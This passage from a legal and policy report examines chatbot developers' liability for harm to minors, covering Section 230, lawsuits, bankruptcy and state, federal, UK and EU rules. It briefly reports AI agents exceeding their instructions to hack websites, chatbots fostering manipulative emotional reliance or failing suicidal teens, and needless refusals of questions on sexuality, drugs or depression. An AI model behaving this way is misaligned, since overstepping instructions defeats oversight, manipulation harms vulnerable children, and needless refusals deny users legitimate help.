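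Higher courts will probably treat at least some chatbot output as speech. People use chatbots to learn about politics and religion, and it would be alarming if a government could freely censor the answers. But protecting that output as speech wouldn't defeat every claim. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. A chatbot's messages to one child about his own plans are closer to the messages in *Carter* than to a book that a game publisher sells to everyone. And a claim that a company failed to check ages or alert a parent doesn't depend on the content of any message.

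### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. It does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the material. A chatbot's developer trained the model that composes the replies, so they do not seem to be information that someone else provided.

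Developers can still argue that the harmful content came from someone else. A model may repeat text from a website almost unchanged, or users may have written the character that a child talks to, as they do on Character.AI. Garcia's complaint disputes the second argument, alleging that user-written characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) says that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* only weakly supports this, because Section 230 is not among the defendants' main arguments listed in Judge Conway's order. Section 230 may not block claims about a product's design in any case. *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not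 shield TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features. Chatbot developers are therefore more exposed to liability than social media companies, which lose Section 230's protection only when a claim concerns their own design.

### What the social media cases imply

In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors. Stan puts the verdicts at $375 million. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that thousands of similar claims were pending in federal court. In August Meta settled with states. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and suggest that it encouraged attorneys general to pursue OpenAI.

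The verdicts show that jurors will blame a product's design for a young person's distress even though researchers still disagree about social media's average effect. They also give lawyers a tested way to present such a case, built around internal documents about engagement. Developers have reason to take this seriously because OpenAI's own records include tests of how often users return.

The jury verdicts against companies that run feeds don't establish that chatbots harm children. Each verdict rests on the evidence in that trial and doesn't bind other courts. Someone suing over a chatbot would need experts on flattery and attachment, and research on these in minors has barely begun. The settlements by Character.AI and Google prove even less about fault, because a company may settle to avoid publicity or the risk of a larger loss.

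The law professor Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like *Garcia* may give plaintiffs false hope of winning in the end. He considers it equally possible that lawsuits will overwhelm the AI industry.

### Who pays when a developer fails

A family that wins a lawsuit still has to collect the money from the developer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. Kentucky can probably continue its case because the pause exempts governments enforcing their laws, but it can't simply seize money if it wins.

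People with injury claims are usually unsecured creditors. A bankrupt company first pays lenders who have a right to specific assets, then the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts, and unsecured creditors share whatever remains. Character.AI's two auctioned assets would bring in about $52 million if the court approves the sales. In a hypothetical case where creditors paid earlier take $32 million of this and unsecured claims total $200 million, each unsecured creditor would get ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million award would receive $1 million. Insurance might add to that.

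Companies that buy a chatbot developer's assets in bankruptcy may owe nothing to families with earlier claims. Bankruptcy courts can sell assets free of those claims, which raises the price and so helps creditors as a group. A buyer that runs the platform would be responsible for what its chatbots do after the sale, but anyone harmed earlier would have to claim against what is left of the old company. Disney could use Character.AI's technology under licence without taking on its past liabilities. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites this as a reason for Congress to impose a duty of care before harm occurs.

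Minors are in a particularly weak position when a developer goes bankrupt. Many states give a child until some time after her 18th birthday to sue, but a bankruptcy court's deadline for claims may pass much sooner. A 13-year-old who hasn't connected her illness with a chatbot, or whose parents don't know that she used one, is unlikely to file in time. She might have an argument that her claim survives if nobody properly notified her of the bankruptcy. In a case about General Motors' faulty ignition switches, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the company's bankruptcy sale did not bar claims by drivers who had received inadequate notice.

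Families harmed by a bankrupt developer's chatbot can only hope to recover damages from a solvent company that backed the developer. Investors normally risk only what they invested, but Garcia alleged that Google did much more than invest in Character.AI. According to her complaint, Google contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied computing power that the model needed to run. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the model and brought Character.AI's founders back to Google.

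Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable in two ways. A component maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a defective product. A company is also liable for aiding a wrong if it actually knew of the wrong and substantially helped. Google argued that it merely provided services, but the judge distinguished a Supreme Court case about Twitter, whose services were open to everybody, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI and Google's own staff had allegedly researched the dangers.

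The court refused to dismiss the two founders for the time being, but let them renew their objection to its authority over them after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstated this ruling when it announced that the court had found the founders subject to its authority. To bring the founders personally before a Florida court, Garcia would have had to show that they controlled the company completely and used it for an improper purpose, which courts seldom find.

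The reasoning about Google could matter for the many small companion apps that run on a larger company's model. If an app fails, an injured child's family will seek compensation from the model's provider. A provider that sells identical access to thousands of customers resembles Twitter and has a good defence to a claim of aiding. That defence is weaker if the model itself is defective, or if the provider's engineers helped turn it into a companion for teenagers.

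## What do laws and regulators require of developers?

A lawsuit usually reaches a developer only after a child is harmed, but legislators and regulators can set rules for every developer in advance. In the United States, the states have passed nearly all the rules written for chatbots. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

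By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS, and legislators in 34 states had introduced nearly 100 bills that year. Ten of the new laws contained specific provisions for minors. Counts based on narrower definitions are lower. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 states in June with laws on chatbots that interact with consumers. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts 12 states that regulated companion chatbots during 2026, bringing the total to 14 with California and New York, which had acted in 2025. Most legislatures finish their sessions by early summer, so the total probably changed little by December. California was an exception, with three more bills on chatbots and children that had each passed one chamber by mid-year, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

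The table gives examples of five types of rule, including two from outside the United States.

| Type of rule | Example | Who must comply | Enforcement and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis protocols | California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Disclosure and crisis protocols | New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
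| Limits on design | Washington's HB 2225, from January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Attorney general, up to $7,500 per violation; consumers can also sue |
| Age checks | Australia's online safety codes | Many online services, including companion chatbots | eSafety Commissioner; up to A$49.5 million |
| Risk assessment | UK data protection law | Companies whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | Information Commissioner; up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
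| Duty of care | Vermont's design code, from January 2027 | Online businesses whose services minors are likely to use | Attorney general; up to $10,000 per violation |

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and several other states have copied it. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

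The law adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. The chatbot must tell them it is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or urging them to engage in sexual conduct.

New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires developers to remind users that they are not talking to a human, detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

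It is unclear whether either law covers ChatGPT. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it could include a general-purpose chatbot with memory. New York's depends more on what the system is designed to do, and OpenAI could point to its written rules against acting as a teenager's friend. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in laws like California's may exclude mainstream chatbots. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions for smart speakers and video games at the industry's request.

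Whether SB 243 requires a break reminder can depend on how its terms are defined. Youth AI Safety Institute testers, using accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, saw no reminder in three-hour ChatGPT sessions spread over several chats. That could violate the law, but only if ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and separate chats count as one continuing interaction.

The two states also give companies very different financial incentives to comply. New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day would total about $5.5 million for one violation that continued for a year, which a large developer could easily afford. If 100,000 minors in California each proved one violation and an injury, the minimum damages would be $100 million. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that the right to sue lets families act without waiting for a regulator. This matters because attorneys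 general are often short of staff, according to JCOTS. MLex (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats have chosen conflicting ways to enforce these laws.

Both laws also leave out many of the minors they are meant to protect. Peart and colleagues note that the crisis duties cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress expressed indirectly. In their tests, most models did far worse when warning signs were spread through an ordinary conversation. A developer could therefore comply and still offer no help to a girl who mentions over several weeks that she has stopped eating lunch, sleeping and seeing her friends.

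### Limits on design features

Washington's HB 2225 goes further by limiting companion chatbots' use of "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, even those who are not in crisis. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* gives the examples of imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that other states also require companies to prevent simulated romance with children.

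Outsiders can check compliance with rules against romantic chats with minors by posing as a teenager and trying to start a romance. ChatGPT refused every romantic prompt in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, so such rules are evidently feasible. In the same test, it still talked like a friend, and a rule that separates manipulative friendliness from ordinary kindness is much harder to write.

Washington enforces the law through its Consumer Protection Act, which requires private claimants to show an injury to their "business or property". This generally excludes personal injuries. A family could recover the money their son spent on presents for a chatbot girlfriend, but probably not damages for his depression when the simulated relationship ended.

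### Age checks and bans

In February 2026, no US state required chatbot companies to verify every user's age in advance, according to AVP Association's *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a summary from the age-verification industry. State laws mostly applied when a company actually knew a user was a minor. As with COPPA, this gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from a Canadian technology-law clinic, argues that accepting whatever age a user enters falls short of any reasonable idea of a duty of care.

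Since March 2026, Australia has required companion chatbot services to protect under-18s from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A service that allows such content generally has to check users' ages first, and asking for a date of birth isn't enough. A developer can avoid the checks by removing the content for everyone, so teenagers can still use chatbots that don't allow it. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots, because it applies to services that connect users with each other.

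The GUARD Act, the leading proposal for a ban in the United States, would require age verification for every user of companion chatbots and bar minors from using them. PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reports that the bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring without opposition.

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, a near-ban on companion chatbots for minors. It would have allowed only chatbots that were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or several other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. His worry was reasonable, because no developer can show that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply.

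### Duties to assess and report risk

Under UK data protection law, a company must assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights and freedoms. This applies to both general-purpose and companion chatbots. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, issued a preliminary notice against Snap, provisionally finding that it had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly to 13- to 17-year-olds. Snap, which had already released the chatbot to teenagers, then carried out a fuller assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

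From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. These public figures could make a less effective chatbot look safer. Suppose that 1,000 users of each of two chatbots need a referral, and one chatbot recognises 900 of them while the other recognises 300. The second chatbot may look safer because its operator will report fewer referrals. The figures would be much more informative if independent testers also measured how many warranted referrals each chatbot missed.

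American courts may also limit what a state can make companies report. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code probably violated the First Amendment by making companies assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content online. The court objected to making companies give opinions on what was harmful. A requirement to report the number of referrals should be easier to defend than a requirement to judge which conversations are bad for children, because the number is a fact.

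#### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Regulators can also demand information without a new law. On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Lennett (2025) explains in *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the orders are for a broad study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. The FTC asked how the companies limit harm to children and teenagers, inform parents of the risks, and test chatbots that act as companions.

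The FTC had published no results from the study by June 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said then that a report was forthcoming and would inform the agency's enforcement strategy (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). He had limited the study to a few companies because he didn't want it to describe an industry that had already changed. By early December, nearly 15 months after the orders, the FTC had apparently not published the report. In the meantime, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, age prediction and a teen mode, so some of the companies' answers may be out of date.

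On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions and hacked websites, and does not mention minors.

### A general duty of care

Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is one of the few American laws that impose a duty of care towards minors online. A covered business must ensure that its design and its use of a minor's data do not cause reasonably foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use. The Act's definitions seem broad enough to include ChatGPT, although it was not written for chatbots.

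Under the Act, the content that a minor views cannot by itself establish distress or compulsive use. This rule should help the law survive a free-speech challenge, and it works fairly well for a social network, where other people write the posts and the company designs the feed. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the developer designs the product that writes the words. If a persona tells a lonely boy every night that it missed him, a court would have to decide whether his distress came from the design or the content.

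### The bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a chatbot law by the end of November 2026, but several bills had made progress. The table shows what each would require of developers.

| Bill | Progress in 2026 | Main rules for chatbots | General duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House in June | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, crisis resources, and break reminders for minors after three hours | No |
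| Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), Senate version | Cleared committee in August | None specific to chatbots | Yes, for online platforms |
| CHATBOT Act | Cleared committee in August | Parental consent for teenagers' accounts, protective default settings, and alerts to parents about suicidal children | No |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Cleared committee in August | No advertising to minors and a limit on chatbots' memory | No |
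| GUARD Act | Cleared committee in the spring | Age verification and no companion chatbots for minors | No |

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable measures against listed harms to users under 17, including suicide, eating disorders and addictive design (Casper, 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*). It would cover social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Character.AI might count as a platform because users share the characters they make. KOSA probably would not cover a private conversation with ChatGPT, so its duty of care may not protect a 14-year-old whose chatbot changes overnight.

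The House and Senate disagree about the duty of care (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. An earlier version of KOSA passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but stalled in the House. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

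The CHATBOT Act relies on parents, who could oversee a child's activity through family accounts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Developers would have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objects to the act in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Like other parental-consent rules, the act would be hardest on teenagers with an abusive parent.

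The Youth AI Privacy Act would restrict AI training on minors' personal data, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). In committee, senators removed families' right to sue and replaced a provision letting the FTC limit chatbots' memory with a 30-day default that parents could extend. Senator Ted Cruz argued that longer memory helps with activities such as learning a language. Senator Ed Markey replied that without a limit, chatbots could keep what minors disclose almost permanently. Markey's privacy argument is sound even though nobody has tested whether memory harms minors psychologically, and letting parents extend the default largely addresses Cruz's concern.

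#### Would federal law override the states?

Whether a federal law would override state laws depends on the bill. The SAFE BOTs Act, an earlier House proposal with rules much like the KIDS Act's, would block states from passing laws on the same matters. It would also fund a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health. KOSA, as introduced, would override only conflicting state laws and let states protect minors more strongly. A weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws could leave children worse off than no federal law.

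President Trump has pressed states not to regulate AI heavily. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) explains that his executive order of December 2025 called for federal rules to displace state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS found that several states concentrated on minors because of this exception. JCOTS also found documented harm among adults, so the exception may have shaped the state laws as much as the evidence did.

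### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act imposes broad safety duties on many online services but covers chatbots unevenly. Parliament passed it in 2023, mainly with social networks and search engines in mind. It applies to a chatbot if users can share its output or their own characters with one another, if it searches multiple websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that only holds private, one-to-one conversations can fall outside the Act, even though teenagers are most likely to confide in that setting.

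In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by bringing all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Peart and colleagues, writing later that year, still described general-purpose assistants as having fallen outside the Act's narrow definitions. If the government succeeds, developers will have to deal with content that encourages suicide or serious self-harm, and Ofcom will be able to fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Rules on illegal content would do little about emotional reliance, because a chatbot can legally tell a 13-year-old that it understands her better than her friends do.

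### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Breaking this ban risks fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities might find the ban hard to use against a merely over-friendly chatbot, because they would have to show that significant harm was likely. Regulators have had more success with privacy law. Mills reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under the GDPR, partly over its age checks.

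The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) may matter more to families. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. The terms of use cannot exclude this liability, even if a child or parent accepted them.

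The directive defines software as a product, including software used over the internet, but it does not treat information as one. Verfassungsblog describes an earlier case, *KRONE-Verlag*, in which the EU's highest court held that a newspaper's bad health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is uncertain whether courts will see a chatbot's replies as information or as part of how the software functions. The second view seems better for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal child, since the software composed the reply for her.

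Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a girl with diagnosed depression could claim if she could prove that the chatbot was defective and caused her depression. Increased loneliness alone probably would not qualify.

A developer can escape liability for a defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. The test is objective, so a company that never looked for the defect cannot rely on its own ignorance. The test also covers the whole time the product is under the company's control, so a developer that keeps updating a chatbot must keep up with new research after release. EU countries can remove or limit this defence in some circumstances, so its availability may vary.

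The limited research on minors could help a developer here, because nobody has yet shown that a warm persona makes teenagers dependent. But if an ordinary six-month study could have shown it, the defence should fail because the danger was discoverable.

The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a company refuses. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its role in the harm was likely. This could help a family that has its daughter's chats but not the company's test results.

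ChatGPT was on the market long before the directive's starting date in December 2026, but it changes every month, and the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the company made the change through a software update. A new model would probably count as a substantial modification, while a small change to the system prompt might not.

### The dispute over a statutory duty of care

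Suppose the developer makes the 14-year-old's chatbot warmer overnight and she starts to rely on it. A disclosure law would probably not prevent this, since the chatbot would still tell her it is an AI. Washington's law would not either, unless the new persona became romantic or manipulative. A ban would end her access to the chatbot if the developer knew her age. A duty of care would require the developer to ask before the release whether the change could foreseeably harm users like her.

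The main argument for a duty of care is that it can cover changes nobody has thought of yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to combine the duty with safety evaluations and published results. It argues that OpenAI could probably have found ChatGPT's missing crisis referrals before launching its teen mode if the law had required these evaluations. That is plausible, because outside testers found the problem within weeks. The group also warns that companies can drop voluntary protections, and cites an estimate that they kept only half of the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

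Specific rules also give companies more chances to secure exemptions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. A broad duty gives them fewer such chances, although lobbyists can still narrow the list of companies it covers.

Critics reply that a company can't follow a rule it doesn't understand. CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026), from a trade group that represents Google, Meta and Amazon, objects that the Senate bills rely on vague standards and replace parents' judgement with federal mandates. Companies already operate under negligence standards that are just as vague, but courts have had centuries of cases to work out how carefully people should drive, and almost none on how warm a chatbot should be.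 A regulator could help by publishing examples and approving particular tests, but JCOTS notes that the states lack a technical agency to clarify vague terms.

The free-speech objection is more serious. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government treat all sorts of protected speech as dangerous to minors. A chatbot developer that feared a lawsuit might block questions about sexuality, drugs or depression, because a refusal is less likely to lead to a claim than a mistaken answer. Minors would lose useful information, and the practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed saw refusals as harmful in themselves. Legislators could reduce this risk by applying the duty of care only to design features and by treating needless refusals as a possible breach.

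A duty towards minors also gives companies a reason to identify them, which may mean asking everyone for identification. Some may decide it is cheaper to exclude teenagers. Ambrose (2026) criticises age verification, content restrictions and bans as ineffective approaches borrowed from social media. Her report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. Her criticism applies most directly to bans, which cannot work without age checks. A duty that protected users of every age would need far fewer checks, and a developer could meet much of it by making the standard version of its chatbot safer.

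Ambrose's targeted safeguards suit dangers that people already understand, such as a chatbot that helps a child plan self-harm. Legislators can describe that danger precisely, testers can look for it, and companies know when they have broken the rule. The safeguards are much less useful against emotional reliance or new dangers from future products. A duty of care suits those better, provided it also requires companies to test their products and publish the results. Otherwise each company would decide privately that it had been reasonable, and nobody could check until a child was hurt.

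Courts have not yet settled how far states can go in regulating chatbots. In August 2026, JCOTS thought it too early to say whether anyone would challenge the chatbot laws under the First Amendment. Verfassungsblog reported in October 2025 that litigation had suspended parts of California's design code. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI will probably survive a challenge, because it only makes them state a plain fact. A duty to prevent emotional distress is at much greater risk if a state uses it to decide what a chatbot may tell a teenager.
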